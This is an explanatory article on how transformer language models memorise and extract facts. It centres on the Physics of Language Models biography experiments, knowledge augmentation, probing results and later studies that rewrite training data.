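# How Transformers Store and Recall Facts: The Physics of Language Models Experiments and the Theory Built on Them

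## What it means for a language model to store a fact

Factual recall is a language model's ability to produce a fact, such as a person's birthplace, from its parameters, without looking it up in a document. Large language models acquire this ability as they learn to predict text. Since 2023, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li have studied it in a series of papers called *Physics of Language Models* by training small models on biographies of invented people. Theorists now treat their findings as behaviour that a theory of recall should explain.

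The experiments start from the observation that a language model may complete a sentence stating a fact but fail to answer a question about the same fact. In an example from *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1 (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), a model trained on a biography of Abraham Lincoln may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with Hodgenville, Kentucky, but fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" A person who knew the sentence would have little trouble with the question. The model's failure is less surprising given what it computes and what its training measures.

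### From text to prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually one token, while a name may take several. The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector that represents it (768 numbers long in the smaller models of the series). A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the two working parts of each layer as follows.

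Attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier ones. An attention layer computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and every one before it. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results, converts them into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. The MLP, or feed-forward part, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector x by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds another constant vector, which can be written as ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Theorists often model such weight matrices as an associative memory, a store that returns a particular output vector for the matching input vector. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector they received. After the last layer, the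 model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

In pre-training, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The cross-entropy loss measures its error at each position as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is log 2 when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches one. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.

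The loss depends only on the text as written. A model can bring it close to zero on a biography by correctly predicting each token from the exact tokens before it, but the loss does not measure whether the model would give the same city in answer to a question. A question uses different words in a different order, so attention combines different vectors, and the network has to produce "Hodgenville" through a computation that pre-training may never have exercised. In the November 2023 talk *Physics of Language Models*, Li (2023) reported that fine-tuning sometimes failed to teach models to state a birthday even when they had zero training loss on a set of biographies.

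Fine-tuning means further training of a pre-trained model on new data, here on questions with their answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning, the method of *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the matrices. The model uses W + AB in place of a weight matrix W, where A and B are thin matrices that hold far fewer numbers than W. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. Allen-Zhu and Li use both kinds. Heavy fine-tuning can make a model forget what it learned in pre-training. If a model still fails after low-rank fine-tuning, which makes only a small correction and leaves the original weights in place, forgetting is a much less likely explanation.

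### Memorisation and extraction

In these papers, a fact is a triple of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as (Anya Forger, birth city, Princeton). Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) call the three slots name, attribute and value in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*. They acknowledge that this definition is narrow but point out that many items in standard question sets fit it, such as (It Happened One Night, director, Frank Capra).

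A model has *memorised* a fact if it can complete the training text that states the fact when given the beginning. It can *extract* the fact if it can answer a question about it after training only on text that states it in another form, such as a biography. Both definitions concern facts stored in the weights. They exclude answering a question about a biography included in the prompt, which is easier because the prompt already contains the answer.

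The distinction is hard to test on ordinary models. Suppose a commercial chatbot gives Lincoln's birthplace correctly. Its training text surely included biographies of Lincoln, but it may well have included the question and its answer too, in which case the chatbot could pass by memorisation alone. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that web text is full of question-and-answer pairs, for example in lists of frequently asked questions. They also describe data contamination, in which test questions leak into training data and make a model's score higher than its ability warrants.

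Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that deleting such questions from the training data and retraining would settle anything, because the deletion would have to catch every close variant, such as a question about the city where Lincoln grew up, a French translation, or a version with broken grammar. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) raises the same difficulty for questions that take a step of reasoning. A model that correctly answers whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year may have worked it out from 1942, or its training data may have included whether his birth year is divisible by two.

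Earlier work on factual recall, as Allen-Zhu and Li review it, had this problem. Before 2023, researchers had found that models trained on internet text could answer many questions about people, places and things. Others had trained probes, simple classifiers that take a frozen model's internal vectors as input, and concluded that a model encodes an entity's attributes in the vectors at the entity's name. Several groups had also noticed that rewording or otherwise augmenting the training data helped. But the question-answering studies could not determine whether a model was extracting a fact or repeating a remembered answer, and the augmentation studies did not examine where in a sentence the model stored the knowledge.

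### The "physics" approach

Allen-Zhu (at Meta's FAIR laboratory) and Li (in late 2023 at Carnegie Mellon University and affiliated with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence) responded by giving up internet data altogether. They generate the training text themselves and train each model on it from random weights, so they know exactly what text it was trained on. In the abstract of their *Physics of Language Models* tutorial at ICML, a machine-learning conference, they contrast this approach with benchmarking. They build synthetic data for one ability at a time, vary its amount, type, difficulty and format, see which changes matter, and then examine the model's internals to find out why.

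Allen-Zhu and Li say they aim to find laws that hold for all language models, not just for one version of GPT or Llama. Such general laws are hard to establish with small networks and invented text. The main model for the biographies has 12 layers and 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, but with a more modern method of encoding word positions. Allen-Zhu and Li have partly addressed this concern by repeating experiments with the Llama and Mistral architectures, with models of up to a billion parameters, and with up to 20 million invented people. Working at small scale lets them train many models that differ in a single respect, which nobody can afford to do with a commercial system.

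The series began in May 2023 with a paper on grammar, *Physics of Language Models*, Part 1, which was published in a journal in 2025. In it, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that the models' internal vectors encoded the structure of the sentences. Part 2 deals with grade-school mathematics and Part 3 with knowledge. Parts 3.1, on storing and extracting facts, and 3.2, on reasoning with them, appeared on 25 September 2023. Part 3.3, on how many bits of fact a parameter can hold, followed in April 2024. Other groups have since adopted the biography set-up. For example, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses it to track recall during training.

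### One hundred thousand invented people

The main data set, bioS, describes 100,000 fictional people. A program draws each person's first, middle and last name from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000 names, making sure that no two people share a full name, and then assigns six attributes. For each attribute, it picks one of about fifty sentence templates and fills in the value. The running example in the series is a woman named Anya Briar Forger.

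| Attribute | Anya's value | Possible values | Sentence templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | October 2, 1996 | 67,200 | 46 |
| Birth city | Princeton, NJ | 200 | 49 |
| University | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 300 | 49 |
| Major | Communications | 100 | 52 |
| Employer | Meta Platforms | 263 | 47 |
| Employer's city | Menlo Park, CA | fixed by the employer | 48 |

Her biography opens "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Five more sentences follow in the order of the table, each using "she" instead of her name. With another template, the first sentence would be that she came into this world on that date. The whole entry is about 73 tokens long. Nobody checked the biographies for plausibility. Birth years go up to 2099, and Carlos Jameson Stokes, born in 2088, has a career at United Airlines.

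The program draws the first five attributes independently and uniformly at random, which is much of why the data is useful. A model trained on real text can often guess a fact it hasn't stored, because names correlate with birthplaces and degrees correlate with jobs. In bioS, Anya's name and university give no information about her birth city, so a model that reliably gives the right city must have stored it.

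The employer's city is the exception. Everyone who works for Meta works in Menlo Park, so a model can learn one city per company instead of one per person. It is also the easiest attribute to guess, because 13.7% of the companies have their headquarters in New York, and a model that always answers "New York" will be right about that often. For both reasons, results for this attribute should be interpreted separately.

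In the basic version, each person has a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order. Allen-Zhu and Li made fifteen more versions that present the same facts in more than one way, which they call knowledge augmentation. They wrote two or five differently worded biographies per person (the number is called the multiplicity), shuffled the sentences, repeated the full name in every sentence, or combined these changes. For Part 3.3, they had the program choose new templates and a new sentence order each time a biography came up in training.

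A second data set, bioR, describes the same people in more natural prose. A Llama model generated each biography from the person's six attributes, and generated it again whenever an attribute was missing.

### Questions about the other half

To test extraction, Allen-Zhu and Li split the 100,000 people into two halves. They first pre-train a model on everyone's biography, for 540 passes over the data in the basic case, until it predicts the attribute tokens with more than 99% accuracy, which shows that it has memorised the attributes. They then fine-tune it on six question-answer pairs for each person in the first half, 300,000 pairs in total, with questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Finally, they ask it the same six questions about each person in the second half. The model was trained on these people's biographies but on no questions about them.

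An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly, with no credit for a synonym or a partial match. This strictness is sensible because many American universities have names that start with the same word, so always guessing the most common first token would get that token right for 37% of people.

The split rules out contamination, because a correct answer about someone in the second half can only have come from the biography or from a lucky guess, and the odds of a lucky guess are known. It also makes it unlikely that a model fails because it never learned the question format, since a model that answers perfectly for the first half has had ample practice with it. A failure on the second half is harder to interpret than a success, because it shows only that this fine-tuning did not give access to facts the model had memorised, and some other fine-tuning might have. Allen-Zhu and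 Li therefore tried a range of learning rates and low-rank corrections of many sizes before reporting failures, and for the negative results they added a larger model of 682 million parameters.

In a variant called mixed training, the model trains from the start on everyone's biographies together with the questions about the first half of the people. The exam on the second half stays the same, so comparing the two procedures isolates the effect of *when* the model is first trained on questions. When the questions are held back until fine-tuning, accuracy on the second half ranges from under 10% to over 96%, depending on how the biographies were worded.

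## When a memorised biography can be used to answer questions

Allen-Zhu and Li found that the 124-million-parameter model, when trained on one fixed-order biography per person, correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people, although it had memorised their biographies.

A model with 682 million parameters, almost 7,000 per person, also failed to answer questions about the second half of the people, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies. Full fine-tuning taught the models to answer questions about the first half almost perfectly, so the question format was not the obstacle. Forgetting was not the main cause either, because low-rank fine-tuning raised accuracy on the second half only slightly.

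The 9.7% is an average over six attributes. The model gave the right birth date 33% of the time but averaged only about 5% on the other five. Birth dates are the hardest attribute to guess, so guessing can't explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li trace it to the date's position, because the date always comes first in the basic data. When the model learns to predict it, the text so far contains only the name and a phrase such as "was born on".

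When the model predicts the employer in a biography, it has already read the person's name, birth date, birth city, university and major. Birth date and city have 13.4 million possible combinations, so together they almost always identify one person among 100,000. The model can learn that whoever was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works for Meta Platforms, which lowers its loss as much as learning that Anya Forger works there. But a question about Anya's employer mentions neither the date nor Princeton, so this association doesn't help the model answer it. Allen-Zhu and Li call this "flawed logic", and their probes of the model's internal vectors support the explanation.

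### Rewording and reordering the biographies

If the model depends on the text around a fact, varying that text should leave the name as the only reliable cue. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by changing the biographies while keeping the model and the length of training the same. A model with five versions of each biography trained on each version about 108 times, compared with 540 times for a model with only one version. The number of exposures to each fact hardly changed, so extra repetition cannot explain the gains.

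| Biographies of each person in bioS | Accuracy on the second half |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the fixed order | about 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

A single shuffle lowers accuracy from 9.7% to 4.4%, even though shuffling is supposed to help. It varies the sentence order only from one person to the next, so Anya still has one biography, and the model can still predict most of her attributes from the sentences that come before them. The shuffle also removes the one feature of the basic data that favoured extraction, which was that the birth date always came right after the name.

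Five shuffles differ from one because they vary the order of attributes for the same person. A given attribute has a 60% chance of coming first in at least one of five random orders, compared with 17% in a single order. When it comes first, the model has to predict it from little more than the person's name. When it comes later, different attributes precede it in different versions, so the model can't rely on the same combination every time.

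Rewording alone helps less. With five wordings in the fixed order, the birth date and birth city still come before the employer, so the model can still use the shortcut. Accuracy still rises to about 41%, perhaps because a model that sees only one biography per person identifies the person partly by its particular phrases. Repeating the full name in every sentence also helped, as did translation into French, which raised accuracy to about 40% in a side experiment that Allen-Zhu and Li mention without details.

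Five versions are enough in bioS, but messier text may need a different number. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), a study of whether facts learned in one language become available in another, relies on this result but uses 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language. It uses this many to imitate how facts are scattered across blog posts, news items and forum replies.

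### Questions from the start of training

Mixed training can also make facts extractable, even without varied biographies. In mixed training, the model sees questions about the first half of the people alongside the biographies from the start. With only one biography per person, it answered 86.6% of the questions about the second half in bioS and 77.7% in bioR, the version in more natural prose. Augmenting the biographies made little difference to these scores. A single biography therefore contains enough information, and the model is large enough, for extraction to work. The failure in the basic experiment depends on what the model has trained on by the time it stores the fact.

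Allen-Zhu and Li tracked accuracy during training and found that the model learned in an unexpected order. It first learned the answers to the training questions, then improved at predicting the biographies of the same people. It took noticeably longer to learn the biographies of the second half of the people, and it started answering questions about them only after it had begun to memorise those biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who studies past exam papers before opening the textbook.

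The order makes sense because a question like "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" gives no date or university that could help predict the answer, so the model can lower its loss only by connecting the city to the name. Once it has done this for 50,000 people, it can reuse those connections to predict their biographies, and it then apparently stores the remaining biographies in the same way.

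In the main experiments, 80% of the training tokens came from questions and only 20% from biographies. Accuracy on the second half fell when the share of questions was lower, especially for biographies with little augmentation. No web corpus has such a high share of questions. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li note that the original Llama model took 2% of its tokens from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The experiment shows that early questions can work, but a developer should not expect 86.6% accuracy from adding a few.

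### Celebrities and everyone else

Real text covers people unevenly, with thousands of pages about Lincoln and perhaps one about a county judge. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding a second group of 100,000 people, the celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. The original 100,000, the minority group, kept one biography each, in a random order. They trained the model on both groups, then fine-tuned it only on questions about celebrities.

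Accuracy on questions about the minority rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies were the same as before. In bioR it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The model seems to learn a way of storing facts from the people whose biographies vary and apply it to those whose biographies do not. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports something similar in a different synthetic set-up. Training on text with little diversity impaired factual recall in unfamiliar contexts. After the researchers transplanted embeddings from a model trained on diverse text, the rest of the network learned a solution that generalised, even though it was trained on the same uniform text.

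The benefit depends on how similar the two groups' biographies are. It was weaker when the minority's sentences had a fixed order but the celebrities' did not, and even weaker when only the minority's biographies repeated the full name. When both groups in bioR repeated the full name, accuracy on questions about the minority reached 82.2%.

Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the celebrities with WikiBook, 16 gigabytes of English Wikipedia and books, which made up half of the training text. The model's English improved, but it still struggled to answer questions about the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li take the celebrity result as a strong sign that the same thing happens in real training, but the WikiBook result makes this less certain. Wikipedia has many biographies of well-documented people. If those didn't help the model answer questions about the invented minority, then web text about well-documented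 people may help with obscure people only where the text about both has a similar form.

### Models that read in both directions

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the trouble with fixed order is specific to models that predict each token only from the tokens before it. They rebuilt their small model along the lines of BERT, an earlier type of language model that uses the text on both sides of a word at once. They trained it by masked-language modelling, which selects 15% of the words at random, blanks out most of them, and trains the model to restore the originals. They trained it for nearly twice as many steps as the standard model. At test time, they gave it as many blanks as the answer had tokens, which reveals the answer's length.

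The bidirectional model, trained to fill in blanked-out words, answered questions about birth dates and majors well but did poorly on the other attributes, both with mixed training and with fine-tuning afterwards. Reading in both directions makes a model less sensitive to the order of the sentences, but it can still learn to predict a word from its neighbours instead of from the person's name. When training blanks out "Bellevue", the "WA" beside it usually remains visible, so the model learns to predict the city from the state. In a question, the whole answer is blank, so the model can't use the state. Birth dates and majors are less affected because a month, day and year can't be predicted from one another, and many majors are a single word, so the model has to learn to use the name.

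### Rewriting the training data of large models

Based on these results, Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers use a small language model to rewrite important but rare material in several ways before pre-training, preferably reordering some sentences. They also recommend putting more question-and-answer data into pre-training instead of saving it for fine-tuning. They warn that without rewriting, a model may recite a text word for word but be unable to use it, in which case the text is a "total waste of model capacity".

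*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the technical report on an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, contains the closest large-scale counterpart to the bioS comparison. It compares three ways of training an early checkpoint of the model on the same Wikipedia text, using accuracy on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.76%, ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.39%, and one pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.94%. The model saw the content ten times in each case, so the 5.2-point gain came from the rewording.

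That gain is much smaller than the 87 points that separate the basic biographies from the fully augmented ones. Some of the difference was expected, because the Kimi checkpoint had already trained on web text, which contains many of the facts in SimpleQA in other words, as well as many questions with answers. The bioS model was trained from scratch. If the celebrity effect holds on the web, it should also shrink the gain from rewriting, because it makes facts that appear in a single wording easier to extract even without rewriting.

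It is less clear whether such gains last through full-scale training. The report on Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites *Physics of Language Models* as the motivation for a series of experiments on encyclopedia pages. The developers chose pages they knew contained answers to an internal benchmark, then used short training runs to compare repeating those pages with training on altered versions.

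| Training text | Benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|
| Repeated pages | 59.5% |
| Question-answer pairs only | +0.1 points |
| Rewritten pages only | +2.3 points |
| Repeated pages and question-answer pairs | +3.2 points |
| Repeated pages and rewritten pages | +4.6 points |
| All three | +6.9 points |

These experiments don't separate training from test data as strictly as bioS does, since a question generated from a page may resemble one in the benchmark. Training on the question-answer pairs alone raised scores only slightly, which suggests that any such overlap didn't inflate them much. The pairs helped much only when combined with the pages, which fits the mixed-training result.

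At larger scale, several methods that had worked in short runs no longer gave a statistically significant benefit, and long runs on a much bigger corpus sometimes scored below short ones. Yandex attributed this to dilution, because each useful fact came up less often among so much other text. Making more passes over the data did not solve the problem. The developers then rewrote about 30% of their collection of factual web pages, which added about 3 points on a harder benchmark in a short run. A long run gained about 5 points, but it also included every other improvement to the corpus, such as better selection of pages. Variety seems to help only when a fact also appears often enough to be learned.

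Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus applies rewriting on a still larger scale. Allen-Zhu, in Part 4.2 of the series (2026), describes it as an application of knowledge augmentation. According to Nvidia, 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion of its tokens scored on average 3 points higher than models trained on one well-known filtered corpus and 7 points higher than models trained on another. Nemotron-CC also uses its own quality filters, so these gains can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

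### What kind of rewriting helps

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of rewriting on 36 recent computer-science papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They continued training existing models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on the documents and general text. One condition used paraphrases, and another used what they call auxiliary views, in which a language model rewrites each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers.

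Paraphrases helped models of 7 billion parameters or more, but only when each training step used a small amount of text. In a run that resembled real pre-training, with 1,024 sequences per step, a 7-billion-parameter model started at 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents. With the amount of text about the documents held equal, repeating the originals raised the score to 37.2%, and adding paraphrases raised it to only 37.5%. Paraphrases together with auxiliary views gave 40.3%, and auxiliary views alone gave 42.3%.

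Lee and colleagues use the dependence on batch size, the number of sequences per training step, to explain why a 2024 study by Hoyeon Chang and colleagues, unlike Allen-Zhu and Li, found that paraphrasing made factual learning worse. Chang's training steps contained about 85 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu and Li's. They argue that a model overfits to a document's wording when it repeats the document in small batches. Paraphrases prevent this, and so do large batches, because they include more general text.

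This explains their own results well, but it is hard to extend to bioS, where every batch consists entirely of biographies and a larger one would only add more. The WikiBook run is also hard to explain this way, since half of its training text was general English and the model still failed. The models' starting points may matter more. Lee and colleagues began with models that had already learned to extract facts from varied text, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's model had to learn how to store a fact from the biographies alone.

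The largest gains come from adapting a model to a small body of text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method that lists the people, places and things in a set of documents and has a language model write about the connections between them. EntiGraph expanded 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million. Training on the expanded text gave 80% of the accuracy gain that the model got from having access to the documents during the test. Plain rephrasing of the same documents soon stopped improving accuracy. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025), Lin, Berges and colleagues had models devise their own ways of studying a text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on the source articles scored 66% on SimpleQA questions answerable from Wikipedia, compared with about 16% for ordinary fine-tuning.

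Lee and colleagues' comparison of eleven generators supports Allen-Zhu and Li's claim that the rewriting model does not need prior knowledge of the facts. The trained model's accuracy ranged only from 38.5% to 40.5% across generators. It did not correlate with the generator's size or knowledge of the subject, and the generator with the least knowledge produced the most useful text.

A generator can still introduce errors. Allen-Zhu and Li knew the right value of every attribute in their biographies, but web-scale rewriting is harder to check. *It's All Training* (2026) criticises both EntiGraph and Active Reading for not verifying new claims against the source, so that claims the generator invents pass into the trained model. The Kimi Team compared each rewritten passage with its original and rewrote each of its other knowledge corpora at most twice, but still lists factual accuracy as an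 unsolved problem.

Adding questions early has side effects. Yandex found that generated answers to questions about age always included dates of birth and death. After training on these answers, the model gave the poet Lermontov's age correctly when asked directly, but when shown an example that mentioned Pushkin's birth year, it answered the same question with "1814", Lermontov's birth year. After the developers also reworded the question-answer data, the fault disappeared in the cases they tested.

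In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had eight pre-trained language models memorise pairs of subjects and answers by rote, with a meaningless token in place of the relation. After fine-tuning on a small set of prompts that expressed the relation in ordinary words, the models could use the memorised facts in that form, so varied wording is not strictly necessary. This contradicts the earlier results less than it seems to, because a bare pair has no surrounding sentences to exploit. The model has to connect the answer to the subject, much as the bioS model does with a birth date. The eight models had also learned from ordinary text beforehand.

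### How much the biographies resemble real text

Real text has neither the templates of bioS nor its randomly drawn attributes, so the original results may not carry over to it. The templates are the smaller concern, because the main results recur in bioR, where a Llama model wrote the prose. Accuracy there was again low with one biography per person and high with mixed training or with celebrities in the data. But bioR still differs from typical web text, since every entry gives the same six facts in about 72 tokens and usually starts with the full name. Allen-Zhu and Li also cite a 2024 study by Zhengbao Jiang and colleagues as confirmation that their results apply to a pre-trained Llama model with 7 billion parameters.

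Assigning attributes at random improves a test of recall by ruling out lucky guesses. But it also means that a few attributes are enough to identify a person, so the shortcut of identifying the person from earlier sentences becomes unusually reliable. Real people's attributes overlap more, but real documents contain many other details that could also identify them. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

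Allen-Zhu has since defended synthetic data more generally. Part 4.2 compares 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on one or two trillion tokens of real text. Differences between architectures seen in synthetic tests of models under 100 million parameters largely reappear in these larger models. This is encouraging for the method, but the evidence is only about architectures, because all 64 models were trained on the same rewritten corpus and the comparison cannot show what the rewriting contributed.

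The repetition may be the least realistic feature of the basic bioS condition, since few facts on the web appear hundreds of times in only one wording. A fact that appears just once may not be memorised at all, which is a different problem that Yandex ran into. The basic bioS condition looks more like a company training a model repeatedly on its own small set of documents, which is roughly the setting in which EntiGraph and Active Reading produced their large gains.

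## Where the model keeps a person's attributes

Question accuracy shows whether a model can use a fact, but not how it arrives at the answer. The explanation for the failures on single biographies is that the model predicts Anya's employer from the rest of her biography instead of from her name. Because this is a claim about the model's internals, Allen-Zhu and Li tested it with two kinds of probe. For both, they froze the layers of models trained on the biographies but not on any questions.

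### Reading along a biography

In position probing, Allen-Zhu and Li run a person's biography through the frozen model and take the last layer's vector at six positions. Each position is the token just before an attribute, such as "on" in "was born on October 2, 1996" or "at" in "had a professional role at Meta Platforms". At each position, they train a linear classifier to predict all six attributes from the vector. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the vector's 768 numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. At "on", for example, it has to predict Anya's employer four sentences before the text mentions it. For the birth date, it predicts only the month, because there are more possible dates than people to train on.

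The model never had to produce an employer at that point in the text, so the probe also includes a rank-2 correction to the embeddings. This correction has about 102,000 trainable numbers, compared with 38.6 million in the full embedding table. Allen-Zhu and Li train the probe on half the people and test it on the other half.

A probe with trainable parts could learn the answers itself, but only for the people it was trained on, because each person's attributes are random. If the probe identifies a test person's employer before the text states it, the information must come from the frozen model.

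In the model trained on one fixed-order biography per person, the probe identified the first token of the employer's name 99.5% of the time from the token just before it, but only 1.2% to 2.4% of the time from the four earlier positions. Always guessing the most common token would be right 1.5% of the time. In the model trained on five shuffled wordings, the probe read all six attributes with at least 99.8% accuracy from the first position, before the biography had stated any of them.

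Models trained on less varied data fell in between. Five wordings in a fixed order made attributes readable earlier than one wording did, and so did five shuffles of a single wording. Adding celebrities to the training data had the same effect on the minority group.

### Two routes to Meta Platforms

Suppose Anya is one of the people whose biographies the model sees but whose question-and-answer pairs are left out of training. After reading "Anya Briar Forger was born on", the model that saw only one version of her biography can predict October, but its last-layer vector shows no sign of Meta, her employer, until "had a professional role at". It has learned roughly to infer Meta from her birthday and university together, whereas the model trained on five shuffled versions has learned to link Meta to her name.

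Both models now get the question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" In the second model, the name already leads to Meta, so fine-tuning only has to teach the model to select the employer when the question asks about a company. In the first model, the association can't produce Meta, because the question supplies only a name. The model could still get to Meta by reciting the biography from the beginning, but the answer has to start with the company's name. Fine-tuning can add a direct link from name to employer for each person in the training questions, which explains the near-perfect scores on those people, but it does not add one for Anya, who is not among them.

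The jump from chance to 99.5% doesn't fully establish this account. A birth date and a birth city together identify almost everyone in the data, yet the probe was still at chance at the next two positions, after the model had read both. If the earlier attributes were enough, the employer should have become readable there, so the words "had a professional role at" also matter. They may trigger the lookup, or the last layer may carry only what the model needs to predict the next token. Allen-Zhu and Li noticed that a birth date could similarly become easier to read after a phrase such as "was born on", but left those results out for clarity.

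In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) separated the two influences. They fine-tuned three existing models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people, always in the same order. They also trained the models on questions about half the people, either after the biographies or mixed in with them. They then froze the models and trained linear classifiers on them, using different parts of each biography as input. The classifiers did much better when the input included the words that express the relation, such as "was involved in work as", than when it contained only the name or only the text before those words.

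The rest of the biography mattered less after mixed training than when the questions came afterwards. For a person's occupation in the Llama model, the name and the relation words alone gave 81.6% of the full text's accuracy after mixed training, but only 47.8% when the questions came last. This supports the shortcut explanation, though in a weaker form than the Anya example suggests, since even the second model got almost half of the full text's accuracy from the name and relation. These models had already learned from varied text before they saw any invented biographies, so they may rely less on context than a model trained from scratch.

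### Attributes that come in pairs

Allen-Zhu and Li built another data set to see which earlier attributes a model relies on. They grouped the six sentences into three pairs and fixed the order within each pair, so that birth date came before birth city, university before major, and employer before employer's city. They shuffled the pairs, varied the wording, and in the main version wrote two biographies per person. They then sorted the position probe's predictions by which of the other five attributes had already appeared, which gives 32 possible cases for each attribute.

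The probe predicted the second attribute in a pair much better once the model had read the first. Birth cities became easier to predict after birth dates, majors after universities, and employers' cities after employers. More biographies per person weakened this dependence, but it remained even with five. Because the program shuffled the pairs randomly, people whose birth date had already appeared did not differ systematically from the rest. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model relies on context than the jump in the basic data is.

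A model trained on a person's facts in several wordings and orders can still link the birth city to the birth date if the date always comes first. Shuffling helps with a particular fact only if it sometimes separates that fact from the one that predicts it.

The employer's city is an extreme case, because a model that has just read "Meta Platforms" can predict the city without using the person's name. In a version with five wordings, a fixed order and the full name in every sentence, the probe could read the employer with 98.1% accuracy before it appeared, but the city with only 58.8%. Allen-Zhu and Li say this is why questions about the employer's city had the lowest accuracy of the six. With five fully shuffled wordings, the difference disappeared, because the city then often came before the employer and the model had to predict it without the company's name.

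### Giving the model only a name

Position probing depends on the text of a particular biography, whereas query probing gives the model only the person's full name between a starting token and an ending token. A linear classifier then predicts each attribute from the last-layer vector at the ending token. Because a bare name is unlike anything in the training data, Allen-Zhu and Li allow a larger, rank-16 correction to the embeddings, with about 816,000 trainable numbers. They again keep the transformer layers frozen.

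Across the versions of the biographies, query-probe accuracy closely tracked accuracy on questions about the second half of the people. Fine-tuning could usually teach the model to answer questions about an attribute when the probe could read that attribute from the name, but not when the probe failed. The same relationship held in the bidirectional model. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a fact is extractable to the degree that the model links it directly to the person's name.

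The match is impressive but not very surprising, because the two tests are alike. The standard question test also leaves most of the model frozen, learns a low-rank correction to the embeddings and a smaller one to the attention matrices, and trains on half the people. Query probing is nearly the same procedure without the question. Their agreement shows that the question format doesn't make extraction fail. It is weaker evidence that the link to the name *causes* extraction to succeed. Allen-Zhu and Li changed only the training text, so the text clearly affects both scores, but the comparison doesn't show that it affects extraction by changing the link to the name.

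The embedding correction also makes the results harder to interpret, because each attribute has its own correction, which can alter the ending token as well as the name. The correction for employer might turn the ending token into a cue, like the word "company" in a question. High accuracy would then mean that the model can retrieve any attribute from the name when given the right cue, but not necessarily that one vector contains all six. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers had no such correction, which may be why they did poorly with only the name.

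Low accuracy is also ambiguous, because a linear classifier on the last layer could miss an attribute that the model encodes in a more complicated way or uses only in its middle layers. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore tried stronger probes. Raising the rank of the embedding correction from 2 to 4 for position probing, or from 16 to 64 for query probing, made little difference. For models that failed, they also let the position probe make low-rank changes to the attention matrices, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Full fine-tuning on questions, an even more powerful test, also failed. These models may still hold the facts in a form that can be reached from the name, but ordinary training does not recover them.

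### Interventions in larger models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) explains that probes show what information a vector contains but not whether the model uses it. Researchers therefore increasingly replace a vector while the model is running and check whether the model's answer changes.

Studies of models trained on ordinary text describe recall in three stages. Early attention layers combine the tokens of a name at its last token, MLPs then add information about the entity at that position, and later attention layers carry the requested attribute to the end of the prompt. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) examined the middle stage in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters. The experiments used 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of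 Angela Merkel is", all of which the model completed correctly.

To find the layer after which the name needs no more processing, the researchers first copied the vectors at the name from one layer into all later layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly was, on average, around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. The vectors at the name are necessary for recall, because when the researchers replaced them from that layer on with those of another entity, such as Bill Gates, the model failed to give the right answer in more than 94% of cases.

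The finished vectors at the name are often not enough. When the researchers kept them but replaced the earlier vectors at the name, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. Later parts of the prompt evidently also used those earlier vectors.

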